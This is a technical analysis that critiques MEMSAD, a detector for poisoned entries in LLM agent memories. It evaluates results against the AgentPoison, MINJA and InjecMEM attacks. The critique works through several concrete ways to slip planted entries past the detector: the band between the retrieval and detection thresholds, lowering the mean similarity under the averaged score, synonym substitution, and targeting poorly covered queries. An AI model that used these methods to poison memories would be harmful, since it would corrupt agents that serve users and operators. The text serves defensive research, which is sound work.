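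The bound fails with probability at most δ. For κ = 2 and δ = 0.05, Gowda compared it with the errors in the MINJA experiment:

| Benign samples | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bound on the error | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

With 50 samples, the error in the threshold is at most about one standard deviation. In the worked example, a threshold meant to be 0.48 could fall anywhere from 0.44 to 0.52. If benign scores follow a bell curve, the false-positive rate would be about 16% at the lower end and 0.1% at the upper end. With 200 samples, the error is at most half a standard deviation, and the false-positive rate would be between about 0.6% and 7%. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples.

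These bounds depend on the scores roughly following a bell curve. Gowda's proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between −1 and 1, but on its own it allows an error of 0.42 in the mean with 50 samples. The much smaller figures in the table come from scaling the error by σ, which is valid for a bell curve but not for every set of scores in that range.

### What MEMSAD caught

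Gowda's main test used 1,000 synthetic memory entries, the MiniLM encoder, 50 benign samples for calibration and κ = 2. It included five entries planted by AgentPoison, ten by MINJA and fifteen by InjecMEM. MEMSAD's true-positive rate was 0.00 for AgentPoison, 0.40 for MINJA and 0.20 for InjecMEM, with no false positives.

These sets are small, and the results vary between them. MINJA's true-positive rate was 0.80 in another test with five planted entries. At a rate of 0.40, six of the ten entries would remain in the memory, and one can be enough for the attack to succeed.

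AgentPoison went undetected despite an AUROC of 0.870 because its planted entries mostly outscored benign ones but stayed below the threshold. In a smaller memory of 200 entries, lowering κ to 1 didn't help detect AgentPoison, but it raised InjecMEM detection from 0.40 to 0.80, with a 10% false-positive rate. MINJA detection was already 1.00 at κ = 2. Raising κ to 3 reduced detection to 0.80 for MINJA and zero for InjecMEM.

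MEMSAD misses many MINJA and InjecMEM entries because their scores overlap with those of benign entries. The separation between the two groups is the difference between their mean scores divided by the standard deviation. Gowda estimated it from each attack's AUROC. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the separation also predicts the true-positive rate:

| Attack | Separation | Predicted rate at κ = 2 | Measured rate |
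|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 1.93 | 47% | 40% |
| InjecMEM | 1.27 | 23% | 20% |
| AgentPoison, plain queries | 1.59 | 34% | 0% |
| AgentPoison, triggered queries | At least 4.0 | At least 98% | 100% |

The predictions for MINJA and InjecMEM are close to the measurements, so more benign samples would probably not improve detection much.

The separation also exposes a gap in Gowda's claim that MEMSAD needs close to the fewest calibration samples possible. Gowda proves a minimum number of samples for any threshold detector and then shows that MEMSAD needs only slightly more. But the proof of the minimum takes the ideal threshold to be the midpoint between the benign and attack means, whereas the proof for MEMSAD takes it to be the benign mean plus κσ.

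The midpoint and MEMSAD's threshold are equal only if κ is half the separation, which means about 0.97 for MINJA and 0.64 for InjecMEM. At κ = 2, the separation would have to be 4. In the worked example, MINJA's separation of 1.93 puts the attack mean at 0.477 and the midpoint at 0.439, well below MEMSAD's threshold of 0.48. With unlimited benign data, MEMSAD's threshold would converge to 0.48, not to the midpoint.

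Even so, 0.48 may be a reasonable choice. The midpoint would catch about 83% of MINJA entries but flag 17% of benign ones, which few operators would accept when attacks are rare. The midpoint also depends on the attack's mean score, which operators can't estimate from benign samples. Gowda's optimality claim is therefore little help in choosing κ.

Detection isn't necessarily reliable with very few samples. Gowda lists one benign sample as the theoretical minimum for keeping the combined false-positive and miss rates to 5% against MINJA. But at a separation of 1.93, the two rates add up to at least 33% wherever the defender sets the threshold. The defender also can't calculate a standard deviation from a single sample.

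### Calibrating with the right queries

When Gowda calibrated MEMSAD on queries containing the trigger, its true-positive rate against AgentPoison rose from 0.00 to 1.00, still with no false positives. The planted entries match triggered queries much more closely than plain ones. Benign entries match triggered queries less closely than plain ones, so the threshold also fell, from 0.482 to 0.432.

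This result assumes that the defender already has queries containing the trigger. A defender who knew the trigger could search for it in incoming queries and new entries. Without knowing it, the defender would have to wait for triggered queries to appear in the history. But MEMSAD checks an entry only once, before the agent stores it, so the attacker can plant the entries first and use the trigger later.

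Rechecking stored entries as new queries arrive might close this gap. A triggered query has a cosine of about 0.78 with a planted entry. If the entry's mean similarity to the history is above about 0.18, one such query would push its score past 0.482. This is a calculation from Gowda's figures, and the experiments don't test it.

The calibration queries matter for ordinary use as well. Gowda measured how often benign entries exceeded thresholds that MEMSAD had learned from different sets of queries:

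| Calibration queries | False positives, AgentPoison test | False positives, MINJA test |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as real queries | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Half on the same subjects | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Random | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Unrelated subjects | 97.4% | 97.4% |

Benign entries score low against unrelated queries, so a threshold set from those scores is too low. On real queries, almost every benign entry exceeds it. The AUROC for MINJA stayed at 0.914 throughout, so it did not reveal the problem.

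Even the best row is hard to reconcile with the main test, in which Gowda found no false positives in 20 trials of 1,000 benign entries and put the true rate at no more than 0.4%. If benign scores were normally distributed, the rate would be about 2.3% at κ = 2. Defenders should measure the false-positive rate on their own entries rather than rely on the published rate of zero.

The topics users ask about also change over time, so the defender has to choose how much history to keep. A short history gives a noisy threshold, while a long one includes outdated queries. Gowda shows that the best length grows in proportion to (σ/Δ)^(2/3), where Δ is how much typical scores drift with each query. If the drift is eight times slower, the best history is four times longer.

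Changing the encoder also requires recalibrating the threshold. Gowda tested six encoders with five planted entries per attack and κ = 2. With triggered calibration, MEMSAD caught every AgentPoison entry and 80% to 100% of MINJA entries across the six encoders. InjecMEM detection ranged from zero with Para-MiniLM to 100% with E5-Base. BGE-Large produced false-positive rates of 9% to 14%. Raising κ to 2.5 eliminated those false positives but reduced BGE-Large's InjecMEM detection from 80% to 60%.

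Some of the encoder results can't have been computed on the same set of items. For Contriever, Gowda reports that MEMSAD caught every AgentPoison entry with no false positives, but gives an AUROC of 0.926. If every attack scores above the threshold and every benign entry scores below it, the AUROC must be 1. The encoder comparison is still good evidence that InjecMEM is harder to detect with some encoders than with others, but it is weak evidence for any particular error rate.

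## What a monotone threshold detector guarantees

A monotone threshold detector filters entries by a score that rises and falls with the retrieval similarity the attacker needs. An attacker who adjusts a planted entry to lower its score therefore makes it a worse match for the victim's query. This follows from the formula for the score, so it holds for any data and any threshold. Gowda proves a version of this for MEMSAD, which examines stored entries rather than queries, and calls it the gradient coupling theorem.

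The embedding e of a new entry and the embedding q of the past query closest to it both have length 1. The retrieval similarity is R = e · q, and the detector's score is D = g(R), where g is strictly increasing. By the theorem, any small change to e that lowers D also lowers R.

### How a small change affects the cosine

For a vector v of any length, the cosine with q is (v · q)/‖v‖. Differentiating with respect to v gives the gradient, the direction in which the cosine rises fastest:

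∇cos(v, q) = q/‖v‖ − (v · q)v/‖v‖³

At v = e, which has length 1, this becomes:

∇R = q − (e · q)e

*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* derives the same result in matrix form, as a projection that removes the part of q parallel to e. What remains is at right angles to e, because e · q − (e · q)(e · e) = 0. This is expected, since lengthening a vector doesn't change its cosine with any other vector. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* that, for a vector of length 1, the gradient's length is sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Moving the entry slightly therefore has the most effect when it is at right angles to the query, and almost none when the two already point the same way.

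A small step δ changes R by about δ · ∇R. By the chain rule, ∇D = g′(R)∇R, so the same step changes D by about g′(R) times the change in R. Gowda assumes that the slope g′(R) is positive, so the two changes have the same sign, which proves the theorem.

In the earlier example with four documents, document A is (1, 0, 0) and the original query is (0.80, 0.48, 0.36). R is 0.800 and the gradient is (0, 0.48, 0.36). Suppose the detector's score is D = R³. The attacker subtracts a tenth of the gradient from A, which gives (1, −0.048, −0.036), and the system rescales the result to length 1.

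| | Before | After | Change predicted from the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.800 | 0.763 | −0.036 | −0.037 |
| D = R³ | 0.512 | 0.444 | −0.069 | −0.068 |

With a detection threshold of 0.45, this step gets A past the filter. But A also falls from second place to third, behind document C, which has a similarity of 0.768. The system returns only two documents, so A is not returned.

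### The same result without calculus

Because g is strictly increasing, the score D falls exactly when the similarity R falls. For any two inputs x and y, D(x) is less than D(y) if R(x) is less than R(y), and greater if R(x) is greater. If R(x) equals R(y), the two scores are equal.

This argument holds for changes of any size, and it covers cases where the gradient is uninformative. For example, R³ has a slope of zero at R = 0, so the chain rule predicts no change there. The maximum similarity also has no single gradient when an entry is equally close to two past queries, because the nearest query switches at that point.

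The attacker's method also doesn't matter. However complicated the encoder is, a change to an image's pixels that lowers D must also lower R. The same is true of word replacements, although Gowda treats them as an exception to the theorem.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker needs a high similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests changes of at most 4/255 per pixel to a query image. It describes an attacker who wants the search to miss similar images, perhaps to avoid having an image traced to its source. This attacker wants a low similarity, so a filter that flags high scores would help them. The defender would have to flag low scores instead.

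The detector must also use the same similarity as the ranking. Suppose a system ranks by raw inner product but the detector uses cosine. An attacker who can lengthen a stored vector can then raise its ranking without raising its detector score. According to *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, only the document's length can alter a ranking like this, because the query's length multiplies every document's inner product by the same factor.

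The choice of g doesn't change which entries the detector flags, if the defender converts the threshold to match. For example, a threshold of 0.6 on R flags the same entries as 0.216 on R³. A defender can compute both R and R³ without knowing how benign and malicious scores are distributed. This contradicts Gowda's argument that R is the natural choice because it is the only version that doesn't require that knowledge.

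The choice does matter when the defender sets the threshold at the benign mean plus κ standard deviations. Suppose benign values of R are normally distributed with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.04. With κ = 2, the threshold on R is 0.480. Applying the same rule to R³ gives a threshold equivalent to R = 0.472, which raises the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 3.6%.

### Lower similarity doesn't always mean lower rank

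Gowda says the theorem shows that evasion worsens an entry's retrieval rank, but it proves only that the entry's similarity to the query falls. If the attacker in the numerical example takes half the step, A's score falls from 0.512 to 0.478, so it would evade a detector with a threshold of 0.49. Its similarity falls to 0.782, but it is still in second place. When only the stored entry changes, a lower similarity can't improve its rank, because the other documents' similarities to the query stay the same.

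Altering the query, by contrast, changes every document's similarity at once. Suppose an attacker changes the query in the same example to (0.60, −0.64, 0.48). Document C's similarity falls from 0.768 to 0.744, yet C rises from third place to first because the other documents' similarities fall further. A detector based on C's similarity would score the altered query lower than the original and miss the successful attack. GGPP uses this effect when it pushes the query away from the right passage.

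For stored entries, a monotone detector guarantees a limit on similarity. If the threshold corresponds to R = 0.60, no accepted entry has a similarity above 0.60. This also holds for a version of MEMSAD that uses only the maximum similarity, provided the victim's query is in the history, because the maximum is at least the entry's similarity to any past query.

This limit can keep planted entries out of the results altogether. If entering the top ten takes a similarity of about 0.68, as in Pathak and Sharma's collection, a threshold of 0.60 excludes every planted entry aimed at the query. But the filter would also have rejected the ten genuine documents already there if they had arrived as new entries, because their similarities are at least 0.68 too. A threshold that fully protects a past query therefore keeps every new document, genuine or planted, out of its results. If the defender raises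 the threshold enough to admit genuine answers, planted entries with the same similarity can also pass.

### The converse and its proof

Gowda also claims that only monotone detectors resist continuous evasion. According to this converse, if D is not monotone in R, some pair of thresholds lets an attacker move an entry continuously to a place where the system retrieves it and the detector misses it. The proof has three steps:

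1. Because D is not monotone, there are two points, e₁ and e₂, for which R(e₂) is higher than R(e₁) but D(e₂) is lower than D(e₁).
2. All vectors of length 1 form a sphere, and a continuous path on the sphere joins e₁ to e₂.
3. Set the retrieval threshold at R(e₁) and the detection threshold at D(e₁). The point e₂ is then above the first and below the second.

A better-ranked, lower-scored point exists whenever the first step holds. Such points occur under MEMSAD's score because it averages the maximum and mean similarities. For example, an entry with a maximum of 0.50 and a mean of 0.40 scores 0.45, while one with a maximum of 0.60 and a mean of 0.28 scores 0.44.

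The first step requires a pair of points whose scores are actually reversed. A detector that gives every entry the same score isn't strictly increasing, but it has no such pair. It resists evasion in this sense yet can't distinguish attacks from ordinary entries, so this kind of resistance isn't evidence that a detector catches attacks.

The third step is a bigger problem for defenders because the thresholds in the proof are chosen after the two points are found, whereas a deployed system's thresholds are already set. Suppose a system retrieves entries with R above 0.68 and flags those with D above 0.60, where D is the absolute value of R. This detector isn't monotone, because D falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as R rises from −0.3 to 0.1. With these two points, the proof's retrieval threshold is −0.3 and its detection threshold is 0.3, both far from the deployed ones. At the deployed thresholds, the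 detector flags every entry the system retrieves.

Now suppose the defender uses the monotone detector D = R with a threshold of 0.75. An entry with a similarity of 0.70 passes the filter, and the system retrieves it. So monotonicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a detector to be safe at its deployed threshold. Safety depends on whether an attacker can produce an entry that is above the retrieval threshold without exceeding the detection threshold, and the converse doesn't answer this.

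The second step also assumes more freedom than an attacker has, because an encoder can produce only some of the directions on the sphere from text. The point e₂ and the points on the path may not be embeddings of any text. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated ideal vectors for planted passages and noted that a real attack would have to turn them into text. When they optimised passages for individual queries, the average cosine with the target query was between 0.95 and 0.98 for four of the five cosine retrievers they tested and 0.83 for the fifth.

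Pathak and Sharma's vectors lost more similarity when they were converted to text. The vectors had a cosine of about 0.98 with the target query, but the optimised texts averaged 0.771. Even so, 92% of these texts were similar enough to enter the top ten. The difference between vectors and texts is therefore a gap in the proof, but it gives a real system little protection.

Images come closer to the proof's assumptions. If e₁ and e₂ are both embeddings of images, gradually blending one image into the other produces a nearly continuous path of valid images between them. But the path may be far longer than a limit of 4/255 per pixel allows.

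### The certified detection condition

The coupling theorem doesn't identify which attacks MEMSAD will catch. For that, Gowda gives a certified detection condition, which compares the attacker's entry with the best benign entry for the same query. Let a be the similarity between the attacker's entry and the victim's query, and let b be the highest similarity between that query and any benign entry in the reference set. The condition is:

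a − b > κσ + η

Here κσ is the margin that the threshold adds to the mean benign score, and η bounds the calibration error. Gowda states that if the condition holds, MEMSAD always flags the entry, whatever the attacker's strategy.

Gowda's calibration bounds for the MINJA experiment imply a σ of about 0.043. With κ = 2 and 50 benign samples, κσ is 0.087 and η is 0.044, so the required gap is about 0.13. If the best benign entry has a similarity of 0.55, the condition covers attack entries above 0.68. But when the system returns five entries, the attacker only has to beat the fifth-best, which may have a similarity well below 0.55. An attack entry can therefore be returned without beating every genuine entry by the margin the certificate requires.

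The proof is simplest for a detector that uses only the maximum similarity:

1. The victim's query is in the history, so the entry's score is at least a.
2. The best benign similarity, b, is no more than η below the ideal threshold.
3. The calculated threshold is no more than η above the ideal one.
4. The calculated threshold is therefore at most b + 2η, and the detector flags the entry if a − b is greater than 2η.

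The second step doesn't follow from b being the maximum of a sample. The threshold comes from benign scores measured against the whole history, whereas b concerns one query. If the memory contains little on that query's subject, b can be far below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.60 and b = 0.40, an attack entry with a similarity of 0.55 exceeds b by 0.15 but can still pass.

For MEMSAD's deployed score, the proof requires a larger gap than the stated condition does. The gap must exceed 4η plus the amount by which the entry's mean similarity to the history falls below b. With 50 samples, 4η alone is about 0.18. Gowda instead uses a threshold of κσ + η, about 0.13, but doesn't derive that threshold.

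These are the assumptions behind the certificate:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The victim's query is in the history | The query is new, or contains a trigger that the attacker has not used before |
| The entry's similarity to the victim's query isn't unusually low compared with its similarity to other past queries | A colluding user fills the history with crafted queries |
| The calibration error is at most η | The benign samples are unrepresentative, or the error is unusually large by chance |
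| The best benign similarity is close to the threshold or above it | The memory has few good matches for the query |
| All embeddings have length 1 | The system ranks by raw inner product |

The first assumption is essential, but Gowda introduces it only in the proof. Gowda states the second formally, but it rules out very little because an attacker designs the entry to be unusually similar to the victim's query.

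Gowda's results cast further doubt on the certificate. After an adaptive attacker replaced words in MINJA's entries, the reported gap was 0.13, above the required 0.08, so MEMSAD should have detected every entry. Instead, 80% escaped detection. Another table in the paper lists 80% as detected, which is still fewer than the certificate guarantees.

The requirement of 0.08 may be too low. The calibration figures imply about 0.13, which would put the reported gap right at the limit. The reported gap could also be an average, with some entries below it. Either would account for some misses, but a defender shouldn't treat the stated condition as a guarantee.

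### When the victim's query is not in the history

A trigger that the attacker hasn't used yet, like AgentPoison's, won't be in the history, and ordinary queries are often new too. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) cites estimates that about 33% of web searches and chatbot queries repeat or resemble other queries. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) analysed a stream of web searches in which 30% of queries had no paraphrase anywhere in the stream. The share with no earlier match is higher than 30%, because the first appearance of each repeated question has none either. A rolling history makes matches rarer because it discards old queries. One person's queries to their own agent may repeat more often than web searches, but these figures don't measure that.

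An attacker can also choose a target query that the defender's reference queries cover poorly. Pathak and Sharma tested a filter that compares each new document with 5,570 reference queries and rejects any document that would rank highly for too many of them. They gave each planted document the same vector as its target query. The filter accepted the planted document for 60.9% of target queries far from the average query, compared with 38.4% of those close to the average.

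A close paraphrase in the history provides some protection. In *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, Schubert (2021) gives the lowest possible cosine between two vectors when their cosines with a third are known. Let a be the similarity between the attacker's entry and the victim's query, and let p be the similarity between the victim's query and a past query. The entry's similarity to the past query is then at least:

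ap − √((1 − a²)(1 − p²))

The highest possible value has a plus sign in place of the minus, so the product ap is the midpoint of the range. For an attack entry with a = 0.78, about the value that Gowda measured for AgentPoison with triggered queries, the formula gives:

| Past query's similarity to the victim's query | Lowest possible similarity to the attack entry | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
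| 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.60 on the maximum similarity, detection is certain only if the history contains a query with a similarity of at least 0.97 to the victim's. If the attacker ignores the history, the entry's similarity to the past query will probably be near the midpoint of its possible range, so the detector may flag the entry even if the past query is a paraphrase with a similarity of only 0.80 to the victim's. An attacker who knows the history can aim for the low end of the range, but must still find a text whose embedding lies there.

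## Where the monotone guarantee stops

A monotone threshold detector limits how closely an accepted entry can match a past query. Some attacks succeed below that limit, and MEMSAD's deployed score doesn't strictly enforce it. Gowda acknowledges that averaging two similarities weakens the guarantee and that replacing words with synonyms can defeat the detector. The paper says little about entries that the detector accepts and the agent still retrieves, and it doesn't apply its theorem to queries. Its claims about averaging and certified detection also have counterexamples that follow from its definitions but don't appear in the paper.

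### Entries that pass the filter and reach the results

Suppose an agent retrieves five memory entries per query, and the fifth-best genuine entry has a similarity of 0.44. The detector scores entries by their maximum similarity, with a threshold of 0.48. It would flag an attacker's entry at 0.52, so the attacker changes the entry until its similarity is 0.46. The detector now accepts the entry, and the agent still retrieves it because 0.46 is higher than 0.44. The score fell with the similarity, as the theorem requires, but the entry lost only some rank.

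The unflagged band is the range between the last genuine result's score and the detection threshold, here 0.44 to 0.48. Lowering the threshold to 0.44 would eliminate the band but would also keep every new genuine answer out of the top five.

In an appendix, Gowda defines evasion as finding a text whose similarity falls in this band, between the retrieval threshold and the detection threshold. Gowda proves that finding such a text within a given number of edits is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This gives a defender little protection, because the proof covers piecewise-linear encoders, which standard transformer encoders are not, and an attacker needs only one text that works.

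The width of the band depends on the query. A detector with one threshold for all queries might leave a band 0.04 wide for a well-covered subject and 0.25 wide for one with few good matches. Retrieving more entries also widens the band, because the last genuine result is then a weaker match.

Competition from genuine documents had a similar effect in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), which examines planted text containing instructions for a language model. The attack was easier when a collection had few documents relevant to the query, and collections with many occasionally resisted it. Larger, newer and proprietary embedding models were no safer. A better encoder may therefore not help if the collection has few relevant documents.

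Similarity limits also performed poorly when tested directly on a medical system. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that plants altered images and reports, optimised to look like ordinary medical data. The tests used chest X-rays and CLIP, an encoder for images and text. One filter discarded items with unusually high similarity, and another discarded items below a minimum similarity. Under each filter, the attack kept a high success rate whether the system returned one, three or five items. These results are consistent with an unflagged band, although they don't show where the planted items' scores lay.

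A few accepted entries can also have large effects when agents share a memory. Gowda simulated 20 agents over 30 steps, with five planted entries and a chance that agents would store retrieved text again. Without a defence, the attack reached 90% of the agents by step 14 and eventually all of them. MEMSAD at κ = 2 let four of the five original entries through, and the attack spread just as quickly. The detector reduced only the number of new planted entries the agents created, from 23 to 18.

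Lowering κ to 1 stopped the spread in the simulation. In a separate test with a memory of the same size, that setting had a false-positive rate of 10%. The simulation is also hard to interpret, because three of the original entries still passed the stricter filter but reached no agents.

### Averaging gives the attacker a free direction

MEMSAD's deployed score is the average of an entry's maximum similarity to past queries and its mean similarity to them. Gowda argues in Corollary 17 that any small change that lowers this average also lowers the maximum. The argument assumes that the gradients of the two similarities don't point too strongly against each other:

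∇mean · ∇max ≥ −β‖∇max‖²

With equal weights, β must be less than 1. The assumption is true in the following example, but the conclusion is false.

Suppose the gradient of the maximum is (1, 0) and the gradient of the mean is (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, which satisfies the assumption with β = 0. If an attacker takes a small step in the direction (1, −2), the maximum rises by 1 and the mean falls by 2 per unit of step size, so their average changes by (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. The entry matches the victim's query better while its detection score falls.

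The proof correctly shows that the gradients of the average and the maximum are less than 90 degrees apart. Its mistake is to conclude from this that every attacker step that lowers one also lowers the other. Whenever the two gradients point in different directions, some steps lower the average and raise the maximum.

The angle of less than 90 degrees proves the weaker claim that the maximum also falls if the attacker takes the steepest route down the deployed score. But an attacker who knows the formula has no reason to take that route.

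The same thing can happen with complete embeddings. In this example, the victim's query is (1, 0, 0) and the only other past query is (0, 1, 0). The attacker changes an entry from (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) to (0.64, 0.24, 0.73), and both vectors have length 1 after rounding.

| | Similarity to the victim's query | Similarity to the other query | Mean | Deployed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
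| After | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

With a threshold of 0.55, MEMSAD would reject the original entry and accept the changed one, although the changed entry matches the victim's query better. A detector that used the maximum alone would have scored the changed entry higher than the original.

Gowda reports that β was at most 0.4 across six encoders, but that bound can hold only for the entries tested, not for every possible entry. As an entry approaches a past query, the gradient of the maximum shrinks towards zero, while the gradient of the mean usually doesn't. The assumption therefore fails for some positions close enough to the query. Even a proof that β is small everywhere wouldn't establish the corollary, because the example above has β = 0.

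The attacker gains by moving away from the average of the past queries while staying near the victim's. Pathak and Sharma used the same kind of movement against a different filter, which counts how many reference queries would retrieve a new document. When the filter rejected a document identical to its target query, moving the document slightly away from the average query was usually enough to get it through. At the median move needed, the document still had a cosine of 0.986 with its target. These documents were ideal vectors, and real text was harder to place. Of the texts they optimised to match target queries, 67% passed the filter.

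MEMSAD's average still limits the maximum, but that limit rises by as much as the attacker lowers the mean.

A defender could instead set separate thresholds for the maximum and the mean and reject an entry that exceeds either. This would restore a fixed limit on the maximum and still catch entries that match many queries moderately well. The false-positive rate would be at least as high as with either rule alone, and the unflagged band would remain.

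### Queries with few good matches

When the memory has few good matches for the victim's query, Gowda's certificate can fail even if the attack entry is also a poor match. Suppose the best benign entry has a similarity of 0.20 to the query and the attacker's entry has 0.35. The gap of 0.15 exceeds both the 0.08 that Gowda requires for the MINJA test and the stricter value of about 0.13 calculated earlier.

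If the victim's query is the closest one in the history, the entry's maximum similarity is 0.35. Its mean can't exceed its maximum, so its deployed score is also at most 0.35. This is below the threshold of 0.48, so MEMSAD accepts the entry, and the agent ranks it first for the victim's query. The example satisfies every condition that Gowda states, including an accurate threshold and a victim's query that is already in the history.

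A separate threshold for each query would catch the entry in this example. The defender could, for instance, flag any entry that beats the best existing match by 0.10. But the first genuine memory about a new subject would also beat the existing matches by a wide margin, and the agent has to store such memories when a user starts a new project or moves to a new city.

Pathak and Sharma already use a separate similarity threshold for each reference query, and their results show how much coverage matters. Their filter accepted a document identical to its target query for 50.6% of targets in their main collection of financial, medical and scientific documents, and for 89.9% in a general web collection. They also tested planted groups of ten documents, adding two checks for suspicious groups. In these tests, cutting the reference queries from 5,570 to 1,114 raised the share of top-ten places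 that the attack took undetected from 44% to 88%.

Additional coverage reduces the problem but may not remove it. Pathak and Sharma prove a limit for any filter that uses only new documents and reference queries:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of groups of planted documents and groups of legitimate ones. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The inequality is a standard result, so the important question is how large the distance is in practice.

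Pathak and Sharma's evidence on that is mixed. A trained classifier perfectly separated the attacks from real uploads in their natural positions, including uploads on niche topics that the reference queries covered poorly. Its AUROC fell to 0.46, about chance, only when they moved groups of real document vectors to positions like those of the attacks. The earlier 4.2% detection rate comes from a test that included such groups, and the classifier flagged 3.8% of those groups.

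A classifier's failure doesn't prove that the distance is near zero, because a better classifier might succeed. The limit's practical importance also depends on how often honest users upload documents in such positions, which the experiment can't establish. The experiment does show that a filter may succeed by recognising unusual subjects rather than attacks. Such a filter will fail when honest users also upload documents on unusual subjects.

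### Replacing words with synonyms

Gowda tested an attacker who knows MEMSAD's threshold and replaces words in planted entries. A program chose replacements from more than 60 synonym pairs, lowering the detection score while keeping each entry in the results. Between 80% and 100% of the changed entries escaped detection, with no measured loss of retrieval success.

Many of the original entries had already escaped detection, however. The table compares the substitution results with those from the main test:

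| Attack | Missed in the main test | Missed after substitution | Words replaced per entry | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, plain calibration in the main test | 100% | 100% | 4.2 | −0.01 |
| MINJA | 60% | 80% | 3.8 | −0.02 |
| InjecMEM | 80% | 100% | 5.1 | −0.01 |

If the two tests used the same entries and threshold, substitution raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points for MINJA and InjecMEM and did not change it for AgentPoison. In sets this small, a 20-point increase would mean two or three more missed entries per attack.

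A small fall in scores can explain much of this. Benign scores in the MINJA test had a standard deviation of about 0.043, so a fall of 0.02 is nearly half a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, with the separation estimated from MINJA's AUROC, that fall would raise the expected miss rate from 53% to 70%. For InjecMEM, a fall of 0.01 would raise it from 77% to 83%. The measured increases are larger, but the samples are too small for us to conclude much from the difference.

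Although the similarities in the table fell, the entries stayed in the results because they remained above the last genuine result, within the unflagged band. Gowda attributes the evasion to words being discrete, but a strictly monotone detector's guarantee covers word replacements too, as explained earlier.

The proposition that Gowda offers as an explanation also limits how far substitution can help an entry evade detection. Suppose each replacement moves an entry's embedding by at most ε. After r replacements, the entry's similarity to the victim's query and its detection score each change by at most rε. When ε is close to zero, both retrieval and detection barely change, so substitution can get an entry past detection only if its score was already just above the threshold.

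Gowda's value for ε is 0.004, which limits the change to about 0.02 for five replacements. That value seems too small for a real encoder, because a move of 0.004 would leave the old and new embeddings with a cosine of about 0.99999. It may have come from dividing the observed change in similarity by the number of replacements, rather than from measuring how far the embeddings moved.

If the embeddings moved further, averaging could also explain the evasion. New words might leave an entry's similarity to the victim's query almost unchanged but lower its similarity to other past queries. That would lower the mean, and with it MEMSAD's deployed score. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter could repeat the attack against a detector that uses only the maximum, and record both similarities for every entry the detector originally flagged.

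The published results for AgentPoison appear to conflict. In one set, 100% of the entries escaped after synonym substitution, while in another, MEMSAD caught 100%. Calibration probably explains the difference. The second set used calibration queries that contained the trigger, which put the planted entries so far above the threshold that a 0.01 drop in their scores wouldn't bring them below it. If the first set used plain calibration, which missed every AgentPoison entry even before substitution, the synonyms contributed nothing to the 100% evasion rate.

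Other results don't fit this explanation. According to the caption of a figure with 60 planted passages per condition, MEMSAD caught all the original passages, and synonyms then produced the 80% to 100% evasion rates. If scores changed by no more than 0.02, at least 80% of those passages must have started within 0.02 of the threshold. Differences in calibration also don't clearly account for the conflicting MINJA figures mentioned earlier. The experiments show that synonyms can help an attacker, but are weak evidence of how much.

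### What character statistics add

Gowda proposes a partial repair called MEMSAD+, which also examines an entry's spelling. It counts short sequences of characters, called character n-grams, and compares their frequencies with those in benign entries. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are identical. MEMSAD+ rejects an entry if either its similarity score or its character score is too high.

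A synonym can have almost the same meaning as the original word but quite different letters, so the character score responds to a change that an embedding may barely register. These are the true-positive rates:

| Attack | MEMSAD, original text | MEMSAD, synonyms | MEMSAD+, original text | MEMSAD+, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, triggered calibration | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
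| MINJA | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| InjecMEM | 20% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The character score helped only with InjecMEM, and even there substitution still reduced performance by 20 percentage points. InjecMEM's entries come from eight templates, so they may contain distinctive letter sequences regardless of which synonyms the attacker chooses. MINJA's entries started as user queries that the agent saved, so their spelling may be closer to that of ordinary memories.

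Gowda's formal result for MEMSAD+ guarantees little against an attacker who knows about the new check. It bounds how far each replacement can lower the character score, but the bound is loose if synonyms can change the score a lot. An attacker could choose words that lower both the character score and the similarity score, whereas Gowda's adaptive attacker minimised only the similarity score.

The comparison lists only true-positive rates. Adding a second reason to reject entries can't reduce false positives, and it may cause more of them among entries that contain product codes, names or text in another language. A defender would need to measure false positives on real memories before using the combined detector.

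### Applying the theorem to queries

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the theorem also holds when the document stays fixed and the query changes. For a known target document t, any change to a query q that lowers a strictly increasing function of q · t also lowers q · t. A filter on incoming queries usually can't use this, because the defender doesn't know which document the attacker wants retrieved. In GGPP, the target is a genuine passage that nobody has reason to suspect.

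One substitute is the query's highest similarity to any document in the collection. But that similarity is also high for ordinary queries with good answers, especially when the user repeats a document's wording. Even Mirabel, which adjusts its threshold to each query, flagged about 31% of ordinary queries on one medical collection.

The highest similarity can even fall when an attack succeeds. In the earlier example where an altered query moved document C from third place to first, the top similarity fell from 0.864 to 0.744. A filter that blocks queries with a top similarity above 0.80 would stop the original query and allow the altered one.

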